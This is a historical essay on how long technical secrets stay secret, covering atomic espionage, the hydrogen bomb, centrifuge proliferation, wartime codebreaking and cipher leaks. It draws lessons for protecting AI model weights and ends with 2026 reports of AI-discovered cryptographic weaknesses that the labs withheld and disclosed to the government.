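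People with more secret information tended to make longer forecasts. Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that the Soviet Union would need at least four more years and that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who knew far less about the project, had guessed in December 1945 that it would take two years. Groves knew that the United States and Britain had quietly bought up most of the known uranium, which gave him a reason for confidence that outsiders lacked. But like them, he did not know the extent of the spying, which was a reason to expect a Soviet bomb sooner.

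The Office of Reports and Estimates, which handled the CIA's early analysis, produced ORE 3/1. The report gave the atomic forecast one paragraph in a survey of Soviet weapons and warned that such long-range estimates were "at best educated guesswork". The early end of its range was only about four months too late. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) found that later analysts kept the range but became more confident in its late end. In December 1947 they doubted that a bomb would come before 1953. On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, they again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

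The analysts' biggest mistake was trusting prewar geological surveys, which showed little good uranium ore in Soviet territory. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Metallurgists could use the calcium to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody knew of a non-nuclear use for so much of it. The shipments implied that Soviet plants might be making up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts discounted this evidence because they decided that Soviet ore reserves could not support a programme that large.

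Gordin adds that many forecasters did not say what they were forecasting. "Five years" could mean five years until a reactor, a test or a useful stockpile. Some people also kept saying five years in 1945, 1947 and 1949, without subtracting the time that had passed.

### Uranium and factories

Judging by its budget, most of the Manhattan Project's work was done at Oak Ridge and Hanford. By Ord's figures, Oak Ridge took 60 per cent of the money and Hanford 20 per cent, while Los Alamos, where the best-known secrets were, took 4 per cent. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American government report of March 1946, accordingly described the monopoly as a combination of stockpiles, plants, raw material, theory, skilled people and know-how that came only from making the weapons.

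A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes of uranium, but in 1943 the Soviet Union had only a couple. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore, and they tried to keep the rest out of Soviet hands. Soviet troops found uranium in Germany, which brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year, according to Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director. Soviet mines later supplied enough ore, but it was often only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while the best Western ore was at least half uranium. The poorer ore required more digging and processing.

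After Hiroshima, Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he wanted. The government used prisoners from labour camps and took industrial equipment from occupied Europe. In 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb. Even so, the first test came four years after this all-out effort began. The Soviet Union had the drawings but still had to make the plutonium. The Americans had needed less than three years from September 1942, without a finished design to copy.

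Knowledge did help the Soviet Union get around its uranium shortage. Without the tip about plutonium, Soviet scientists might have put more effort into separating uranium-235, which would have been slower and more expensive with the ore they had. Assadi argues that the Western failure to protect bomb designs therefore undermined the attempt to control uranium.

### How much time espionage saved

Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project run from nothing to about three years. According to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years. In April 1951, staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that all the known spies together had saved it at least 18 months. Holloway thinks that without spying the first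 Soviet bomb would have come in 1951 or 1952, two to three years later than it did.

Spying may have saved the Soviet Union a lot of time, partly by helping it avoid wrong turns. The Americans had built three uranium separation plants, each using a different process, before they learned that gaseous diffusion was the best. Fuchs had inside knowledge of that process. Ord cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who estimates that spying saved two years, mainly because Soviet scientists heard about plutonium in March 1943 and would otherwise have had to wait for the Smyth Report in August 1945. The first Soviet bomb was also a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Two spies had supplied the design separately, which reassured the bomb's builders that it was not an American trick.

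The sceptics point to how the Soviet Union handled the information. Lavrentii Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, suspected during the war that the reports were disinformation meant to make the Soviet Union waste money, and the programme stayed small until Hiroshima. Soviet scientists then checked and repeated the American work. Gordin has argued elsewhere that this checking may have taken as much time as the documents saved, although he agrees that the documents reduced the risk of failure. Wellerstein also doubts that anyone can reliably estimate the time saved.

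Assadi replies that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, which seems right. But a quicker design would not have brought the test forward much if the builders were still waiting for plutonium. The early tip about plutonium may have affected the date more than the detailed drawings of October 1945, because it influenced which factories the Soviet Union built. One to two years is a reasonable middle estimate, though it depends on historians' judgement of how the programme would have gone without this information.

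### What Ord and Assadi conclude for AI

Ord uses the bomb to warn AI developers who plan to build a more powerful system first and work on its safety at the last moment. Even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, he expects key ideas to reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough, which would leave the leader little time. The MAUD summary fits the short end of his range, but plutonium fits less well. American scientists worked out in May 1940 that it should make a bomb, and Soviet scientists learned of it almost three years later.

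Ord also gives reasons for caution. The bomb projects took place during a world war and were meant to produce a weapon, while much AI development happens in companies. Only the Soviet Union spied on the bomb so successfully, and it had a supply of foreign sympathisers that few governments could match. He still guesses that spying will remain effective.

Assadi expects different motives for theft in AI, including nationalism, money and a belief that software should be open to everyone. Companies cannot vet staff as governments do, and the penalties for stealing from companies are lower. But strict vetting also has drawbacks. The United States deported the aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven suspicions of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

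Assadi also argues that spying will matter most if AI progress depends on a few abstract insights, which are easy to pass on. If progress comes mostly from training larger models on more chips, stolen ideas will help less, because the thief still has to pay for the training.

That argument and the comparison with the bomb both fit stolen model weights poorly. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, and it still had to build the factories, whereas stolen weights are the finished product. Chips are somewhat like uranium in that governments can restrict their sale, but running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

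## Nuclear secrets after 1950, and the Pentagon's 1970 estimate

The hydrogen bomb is a better test of how long an idea can stay secret than the first atomic bomb, because spies probably contributed much less to its spread. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to make light atoms fuse, which releases far more energy. In early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam, at Los Alamos, worked out how to do this in two stages. Their design lets the explosion be made almost as large as desired, and the United States first tested it in November 1952. Four other countries had two-stage bombs before the public learned how the design worked.

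### How long the two-stage idea lasted

The table counts from Teller and Ulam's joint report of March 1951.

| Event | Date | Time since March 1951 | Time since that country's first fission test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet two-stage test | 22 November 1955 | 4 years 8 months | 6 years 3 months |
| First successful British test | 8 November 1957 | 6 years 8 months | 5 years 1 month |
| First Chinese test, at reduced power | 28 December 1966 | 15 years 10 months | 2 years 2 months |
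| Chinese test at full power | 17 June 1967 | 16 years 3 months | 2 years 8 months |
| First French test | 24 August 1968 | 17 years 5 months | 8 years 6 months |
| Public disclosure | November 1979 | 28 years 8 months | |

Some histories date the first hydrogen bomb test to August 1953 for the Soviet Union and May 1957 for Britain. But that Soviet bomb had only one stage, and Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* counts the November 1957 test as Britain's first success.

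Klaus Fuchs attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946 and passed on what he knew to the Soviet Union. He left Los Alamos that June, almost five years before Teller and Ulam had their idea. Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theorists during the war, wrote in a secret history in 1952 that every important point of the 1946 programme had turned out to be wrong. He argued that Soviet scientists would also have failed if they had followed Fuchs's information. Teller replied that Fuchs had worked on a design that already contained part of the later idea. Both men had a political stake in whether Fuchs had given away something useful, because if he had, the officials who held back Teller's work after the war had wasted a lead.

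Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, suggested that the secret had escaped in fallout. Wind carries radioactive debris from a test a long way, and chemists can learn a lot about a bomb from a sample. American scientists had used debris from the 1949 Soviet test to identify the type of bomb. Vannevar Bush wanted to postpone the American test of November 1952, partly because he was sure that Soviet scientists would learn from its debris. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that this had probably happened, but said he could not prove it.

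Soviet documents that came out later make this less likely. The first record of the Soviet idea is a short January 1954 memo by Andrei Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich. Wellerstein and Geist write in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2017) that it looks like a development of the single-stage bomb the Soviet Union had tested five months earlier. They found no sign that Soviet scientists knew how the American design worked. Even after building their own two-stage bomb, the scientists were unsure whether the American ones used the same principle, which would be odd if they had learned it from a spy or from American debris. A book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman nevertheless blamed a spy at Los Alamos. Historians called the case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). Wellerstein and Geist think the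 Russian security services would have claimed the credit by now if they could, because doing so would have discredited Sakharov, who became a dissident.

Britain may have learned the American secret of the hydrogen bomb from Soviet fallout. Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris of the 1955 Soviet test. The United States had given them samples because it wanted their opinion. The Soviet designers had probably worked out the idea for themselves. The story about Britain depends on Bethe's memory of a conversation almost thirty years earlier.

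The Chinese and French intervals are long mainly because both countries started late. China began studying fusion weapons in December 1960, after the Soviet Union broke a promise to supply a sample atomic bomb. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) recounts how Chinese scientists spent much of the next five years on approaches that did not work. One was a single-stage Soviet design, and nobody has explained how they got it. They also borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 to look for clues, but found only a sentence saying that Teller had had a brilliant idea.

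In the autumn of 1965 the physicist Yu Min and more than fifty colleagues went to Shanghai to use its computers. A programmer entered a wrong number, and the absurdly good result gave them a clue. By early November Yu had the two-stage idea, and calculations supported it. Zhang says China managed this without foreign help, which seems fair for the idea that worked. Some accounts say that Fuchs discussed hydrogen bombs with a Chinese scientist in 1959, after his release from prison, but the line of research that conversation may have influenced was a dead end.

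French scientists had American computers and knew that hydrogen bombs worked, but until 1966 the defence ministry would not pay for research on them. President de Gaulle then realised that China might build one before France did, and demanded a test by 1968. In April 1967 Michel Carayol, an engineer at the weapons laboratory at Limeil, wrote a short paper containing the two-stage idea. His superiors did almost nothing with it. That September Sir William Cook, who had directed Britain's hydrogen bomb research, passed some brief technical information to the French military attaché in London. It convinced the managers that Carayol was right.

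In *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, Billaud and Journé (2008) estimate that the British tip saved one or two months, because Carayol's design was already on the list for testing. Pierre Billaud had run Limeil and had reason to stress the French contribution, but Carayol's paper did come first. Billaud and Journé say that without the paper, the French would have had trouble understanding the tip and might have suspected a trick. They are almost certain that the British government approved the tip, in the hope that de Gaulle would let Britain into the Common Market.

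France had the two-stage idea about sixteen years after the Americans, but only about fifteen months after de Gaulle made the bomb a priority. China had it about five years after starting research. A rival that takes a long time to catch up may simply not have been trying.

### Public disclosure and later leaks

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Other information normally becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it.

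The government invoked it in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how the writer Howard Morland interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and pieced together an explanation of the hydrogen bomb. The government accepted that the information was in the public domain, but objected that Morland had combined concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A judge issued a preliminary injunction against publication. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that covered much of the same ground. The government dropped the case, but by suing it had already revealed that Morland was roughly right. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

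Zhang and Henderson think the doctrine could apply to AI. If people could extract secret design information from an open-weight model, the weights themselves might be "born secret".

The United States has also lost details of particular warheads, which are harder to work out independently than a general principle. In 1995 a Chinese agent gave the CIA a document containing design information about the W88, a modern American warhead. CSIS's *Keep it Secret, Keep it Safe* says the theft is still a mystery in the public record, so nobody outside government can date the first unauthorised copy. The same article describes Jonathan Toebbe, a naval engineer who smuggled out submarine reactor designs on printed pages over several years. The FBI caught him because he offered them to Brazil, which reported him. CSIS thinks the FBI probably would not have known if he had offered them to Russia or China.

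### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore began testing how well secrecy protected the design of a fission bomb. At the time four countries had tested one, and officials wondered which would be the next, or "Nth". The laboratory hired three physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons. It asked them to design a bomb that would give a small country significant influence over other countries. They could use only unclassified information and had basic computing and technical support.

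The experiment ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory's weapon experts apparently judged the design credible, though large parts of the published summary are blacked out. Secrecy about the basic design would therefore have delayed a competent small team by a few years at most. The physicists did not have to build the bomb or obtain the uranium or plutonium for it, and they knew from the start that such a bomb was possible.

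### How centrifuges spread

A country with a bomb design still needs fissile material, and the gas centrifuge made that material easier to get. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate out the slightly lighter uranium-235. A centrifuge plant uses much less electricity than the gaseous diffusion plants at Oak Ridge did, and it can be smaller and easier to hide. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but gave up on them.

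After the war the Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on enriching uranium. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, helped to develop a simple centrifuge that worked well. The Soviet authorities let him go home in 1956. He had no papers with him, but he remembered enough to rebuild the centrifuge at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960, with American government money. In 1960 the United States classified centrifuge research and persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same. By then Zippe's reports from Virginia were in circulation.

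In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up a joint company, Urenco, to enrich uranium with more advanced centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined one of its Dutch subcontractors in 1972. He helped translate secret design documents, and at the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with copied designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in about 1978 and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

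From the late 1980s, Khan and a network of middlemen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television a few months later.

Not all of Khan's customers did as well as Pakistan. Iran bought its first designs and parts in 1987 and announced its first enriched uranium in 2006. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without having run a production plant. Both countries probably struggled partly because they lacked Khan's years among the engineers who made the centrifuges, though Iran also suspended work for a time during negotiations.

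### Do documents give enough help?

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapon designers for a 1995 article. They concluded that tacit knowledge mattered so much that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, later generations would have the documents but lack the judgement to use them properly. One of their examples was Britain, which took more than five years to get from a government decision in January 1947 to its first test, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

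The American government later had trouble repeating its own work. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge made a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, until 1989. When the government wanted more of it in the 2000s, few records remained and most of the people who had made it had left. New staff followed the old process, but the material came out wrong. They eventually discovered that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential, though the first makers had not known it. The problem delayed work to refurbish a warhead by about a year.

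R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, reached a very different conclusion about centrifuges in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and argued that a small team can build simple centrifuges without foreign help. If he is right, controls on exports and information cannot stop a determined country from enriching uranium.

Both arguments can be right, because the tasks are different. The new makers of Fogbank had to match an old material closely enough for the warhead to behave like the ones the United States had tested. A country that wants its first bomb can make up for inefficient centrifuges by building more of them. Tacit knowledge protects an exact or advanced product much better than it protects a crude one that works.

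### Why only nine states have the bomb

The United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons. Many experts once expected far more countries to have them. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make a bomb had made one. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have the capability by the 1970s. After India's test in 1974 the CIA listed ten more candidates. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built weapons since then, and South Africa dismantled its six.

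Carl Robichaud, who has spent years funding work on nuclear security, argues in the magazine Asterisk that the forecasters treated the problem as a technical one when it was mostly political. Most governments weighed the risks and benefits and decided against the bomb. The United States promised to defend allies that did without it, and the Soviet Union kept its allies from trying to build one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every other country promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted international inspections. After 1974 the countries that exported nuclear equipment tightened their rules. Governments that still sought the bomb risked sanctions or attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

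Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than any of these. He also stresses that enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to get and require special plants that inspectors can watch. If Kemp is right, this barrier is lower than it looks, which makes the political explanation more important.

Robichaud suggests that computing power could serve as a similar control point for AI, because developers train large models in data centres that governments can find. Governments also gave up the bomb because pursuing it was expensive and dangerous, and because many had an ally to protect them. But a company or criminal group that obtained a copy of a frontier model would have few such reasons not to use it.

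### The Pentagon asks how long secrets last

In late 1969 the Defense Science Board (1970), a group of scientists and engineers who advise the US Department of Defense, set up a task force on secrecy. Its chairman was Frederick Seitz, who with Bethe had written the 1946 forecast of the Soviet bomb. Teller was a member. The department asked the task force, among other things, how long classified information could be expected to stay unknown to potential enemies.

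The task force answered that "one may guess" that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and that nobody should rely on keeping vital information secret for more than one year. In his covering memo, Seitz was more pessimistic, calling five years unlikely for classified information in general and one year more reasonable. Five years therefore appears in the same report both as an average and as something close to an upper limit.

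These figures were the judgement of experienced people. The task force talked to weapons scientists and to officials such as Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, but its report doesn't list secrets with their start and end dates. The task force also counted a secret as over when others learned it by any route, including spying and independent discovery, so its figures combine the time until the first unauthorised copy with something close to the time until the first rival capability.

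The task force's reasons were mostly historical. The Soviet Union had quickly learned about the wartime bomb project despite very strict secrecy. Officials and journalists often disclosed classified information. A capable group could often rediscover a technical fact once it decided the effort was worthwhile. The task force also thought that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret, and gave the feasibility of the atomic bomb as an example.

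The report overstated its evidence on the hydrogen bomb. It says that neither Britain nor China was "long delayed" in developing one, despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. Counting from March 1951, Britain took almost seven years and China almost sixteen. Only the Soviet Union took less than five. The claim fits China better when counting from its first fission test, but that interval measures how fast China worked and is a poor guide to how long the Americans kept their secret. The members also wanted the government to classify less, and a short estimate helped their case.

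The task force thought the Pentagon could cut its classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 per cent. Under the existing rules, much of the technical information marked Top Secret took twelve years to become public. The task force wanted each document to have its own expiry date, usually one to five years away, with extensions only for a good reason. Officials could then guard the remaining secrets more strictly.

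The Pentagon's 1970 task force thought most research should be open from the start. It credited openness with speeding up American work on computers, microwave electronics and nuclear reactors, and complained that secrecy often kept information from friends more effectively than from enemies. Weapons laboratories were also finding it harder to recruit the best scientists.

The task force would have kept secrecy mainly for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and for the period just before a weapon went into service. By that reasoning, a developer should guard a model's weights more carefully than most of its research. Separately, the task force would have kept war plans, intelligence sources and weapon weaknesses that the military had not yet fixed secret.

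Some members wanted to go further and give up secrecy altogether, even if the Soviet Union did not, but the group decided the country would not accept this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy*, written the week Seitz died in 2008, called the report's critique of secrecy still pertinent.

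## Codebreaking and secret ciphers, 1940–2026

By 1970, Britain had hidden its reading of German wartime ciphers from the British public for thirty years. That year, the Pentagon's task force guessed that a tightly held secret lasts about five. Codebreaking secrets can outlast weapon designs because a country can use them without revealing them. A bomb test releases debris that foreign chemists can collect, but a country can read another's messages for decades without being noticed.

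A cipher is a method of scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key, usually a number, can unscramble it. Cryptographers have kept three kinds of secrets about ciphers: that they can read messages in someone else's cipher, that they have discovered a new idea, and how a cipher inside a product works.

### Reading other countries' messages

Germany's Enigma machine scrambled each letter through wired wheels that turned as the operator typed. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring in December 1932, with the help of documents that a German official had sold to France. Poland shared its methods with Britain and France in July 1939, and codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England began reading wartime Enigma messages in January 1940.

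The Soviet Union found out about Britain's codebreaking within about three years. John Cairncross, who had sent Moscow the summary of the MAUD report, went to work at Bletchley Park in 1942 and passed on decoded messages. Germany, the country Britain most needed to keep the secret from, did not find out before the war ended. Władysław Kozaczuk described the Polish codebreaking work in a book published in Polish in 1967, but few people in the West noticed. F. W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* made the British success famous in 1974, 34 years after it began.

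About 9,000 people worked for Bletchley Park by early 1945. If each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of exposing the secret, the total chance of exposure each year would have been about 60 per cent, and the secret would probably have come out within a year or two. The staff were evidently much more discreet than that. They had signed the Official Secrets Act, most of them believed in the work, and each knew only a small part of it.

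The American effort to read Soviet spy cables, later called Venona, had almost the opposite history. Codebreakers made their first important breaks in 1946. William Weisband, a Soviet agent who worked alongside them, told Moscow about the project within a few years, and Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who was also a Soviet agent, learned of it in 1949. The American government did not make the project public until 1995. Moscow had known about it for more than four decades by then, although it could not take back the cables it had already sent.

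Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million. They arranged for many of the machines to use weak ciphers that they could break. The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. In February 2020, almost fifty years after the purchase, the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the story, based on the agencies' internal histories.

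Customers became suspicious much sooner. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected that its Crypto AG machines were compromised, but a company mathematician persuaded its officials to keep using them. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. He had known nothing about the owners, but he began asking questions after his release, and in 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had rigged the machines. Some customers left, but many stayed. The Soviet Union and China had never bought the machines. The secret lasted 25 years if we count to 1995, but the operation kept producing intelligence long after that because customers who read the report still had no proof.

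### Ideas that outsiders found again

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, usually by courier. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, showed that in principle they did not need to. The receiver could publish a key for scrambling messages and keep secret a different key for unscrambling them. This is now called public-key cryptography.

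Ellis did not have a practical method, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The receiver picks two prime numbers and publishes their product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the two primes, and finding them from the product would take far too long if the primes are big enough.

In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key while an eavesdropper listens. Suppose they publicly choose the numbers 2 and 11. Anna secretly picks 3, works out 2³ = 8, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 8. Ben secretly picks 4, works out 2⁴ = 16, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 5. Anna then works out 5³ = 125, and Ben works out 8⁴ = 4,096. Both results leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so 4 is their shared key. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who has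 seen only the public numbers and the two remainders they sent has no quick way to find the key.

American academics knew none of this. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography and the key exchange in November 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in April 1977 with RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ admitted in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died, that it had made these discoveries first.

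Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. Differences that turn up more often than chance would produce reveal information about the key. IBM researchers had discovered the method by 1974, while designing a cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA already knew about it and asked them to keep it secret.

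| Idea | Found in secret | Published by outsiders | Gap | Official or company admission | Time since secret discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months | December 1997 | 27 years 11 months |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | December 1997 | 24 years 1 month |
| Key exchange | 1974 | November 1976 | 2–3 years | December 1997 | 23–24 years |
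| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | August 1990 | about 16 years | May 1994 | about 20 years |

The median of these four gaps is about five years, which happens to match the task force's guess. But three of the four come from one small group at GCHQ, and the sample can't include secret ideas that outsiders haven't yet found.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret longest, even though a clue to it was public. The government published DES in 1975, including the cipher's central tables of numbers, but not the reasons for choosing them. Many outsiders suspected that the NSA had used the tables to hide a weakness. When Eli Biham and Shamir published the attack in 1990, they found that DES resisted it surprisingly well and that small changes to the tables made the cipher much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that the team had chosen the tables to resist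 the attack. Only a handful of academics studied ciphers in the 1970s, which probably explains much of why the secret lasted sixteen years.

The NSA gave outsiders a more direct clue in the 1990s. The government published SHA, an NSA-designed standard for producing short fingerprints of computer files, in 1993 and replaced it in 1995 with a slightly altered version, saying only that the change fixed a flaw. In 1998, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that worked on the old version but not the new one. Comparing the two versions showed researchers where to look for the flaw, much as the deleted sentence in the Smyth Report had helped its Soviet readers.

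GCHQ gained little from keeping public-key cryptography secret. It was too slow to be practical on the computers of the time, and the agency had made little use of it before academics discovered it independently. Secrecy about differential cryptanalysis was more useful, because other countries designed ciphers without knowing about an attack that the NSA could use against those ciphers.

### Ciphers hidden inside products

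The Dutch-born cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Manufacturers have often ignored this advice and kept the cipher secret as well. But every customer gets a copy of the cipher inside the product.

Rivest designed the RC4 cipher in 1987 for his company, RSA Data Security, which licensed it as a trade secret. In September 1994 someone anonymously posted a description on an internet mailing list, and people with licensed copies confirmed that it gave the same results as their software. The secret had lasted seven years. Nobody has established whether the poster took apart the software or had inside access.

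A5/1, a cipher designed in 1987, encrypted calls on European mobile phones. An outline leaked in 1994, and in 1999 Marc Briceno worked out the complete design from an ordinary handset. Within months, Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described how to break it on a personal computer. Secrecy delayed academics by about twelve years, during which phone companies built networks around a weak cipher they could not easily replace.

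TETRA is a radio standard, published in 1995, that police forces, armies and power companies use in more than a hundred countries. Its ciphers stayed secret until July 2023, when the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue announced that it had extracted them from a Motorola radio. One of them, TEA1, officially used an 80-bit key, but a hidden step cut this to 32 bits, leaving about four billion possible keys, which a laptop could search in about a minute. Later that year, the standards body behind TETRA agreed to publish the ciphers.

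These 28 years probably overstate how long the weakness stayed secret. A US diplomatic cable from 2006, which WikiLeaks later published, describes the encryption on TETRA radios for export as less than 40 bits. Intelligence agencies also had good reason to study police radios and would have had no reason to publish their findings. TETRA's secrets were kept from the public longer than A5/1's, partly because fewer hobbyists owned the radios and partly because Midnight Blue had to get past the protections of the chip that ran the ciphers.

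AI companies avoid this risk as long as they keep their model weights on their own servers and sell only their models' answers. A company that installs its weights on customers' phones or robots faces much the same risk as the makers of TETRA radios.

### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Elliptic-curve cryptography resembles the key exchange between Anna and Ben, but uses points on a curve instead of ordinary numbers. This allows much shorter keys. Its users must agree on a curve, and a US standard adopted in 2000 recommended several supplied by the NSA. A procedure had generated the curves from long "seed" numbers, and the NSA did not explain where it got the seeds. Some cryptographers feared that it had tried many seeds until one produced a curve it could break.

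An NSA employee recalled making the seeds from a joke phrase, so people spent years guessing phrases. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a bounty for the answer in 2023. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that an internal version of its model Claude had solved the problem in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the computer's clock. Valsorda reproduced the result. This origin makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible, since someone searching for a bad seed would be unlikely to end up with one that came from the clock.

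The answer had stayed hidden for 26 years, though probably no one was still guarding it. People had searched in the wrong place because they believed the only witness, who misremembered it. Other secrets could also be uncovered if they have survived only because nobody has had the patience to try enough possibilities.

### The weaknesses withheld in 2026

By then, AI models were also finding new attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described one attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing messages, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The company could publish both because neither affected any system in use.

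Later that year it found something that it did not publish. On 2 December the NSA told the operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, ciphers designed to resist future quantum computers. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some ciphers "currently in use". In a joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

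Many people confused these discoveries with papers that Anthropic had published two days earlier about a theoretical attack on some post-quantum ciphers. That attack would need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the secret discovery concerned other algorithms and was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had heard about it from the United States through classified channels.

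In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They had also tightened security around their most capable models. This makes sense because someone who stole such a model might be able to repeat the discovery without the researchers' notes.

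*AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report of 7 December that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography. The newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known about the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated the finding in November.

If that is right, a rival first had the capability a month or two after the discovery, compared with at least two years for the ideas at GCHQ and IBM. The comparison is not quite fair, because "replicated" could mean that OpenAI had heard there was something to find, which would have made the search much easier, although the companies' use of "separately" suggests otherwise. The work may also have started before October. VandeHei (2026) says in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration and the companies had been discussing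 progress on the underlying mathematics since the summer, and that Google had also made progress.

The discovery's existence therefore stayed out of the news for between two and six months, and the method was still secret in early December. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the weakness breaks any cipher or only makes one somewhat easier to attack. But anyone looking for the weakness now knows that it exists, that an AI model can find it, and probably which kind of cipher to study.

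### Whether to slow the research

The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work to be done by a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

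The NSA disputes the claim that it asked for a pause, as Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The companies' joint statement does not mention a request or announce a pause. In it, the companies defend testing models for these abilities before release, on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that "American labs are not the only research labs".

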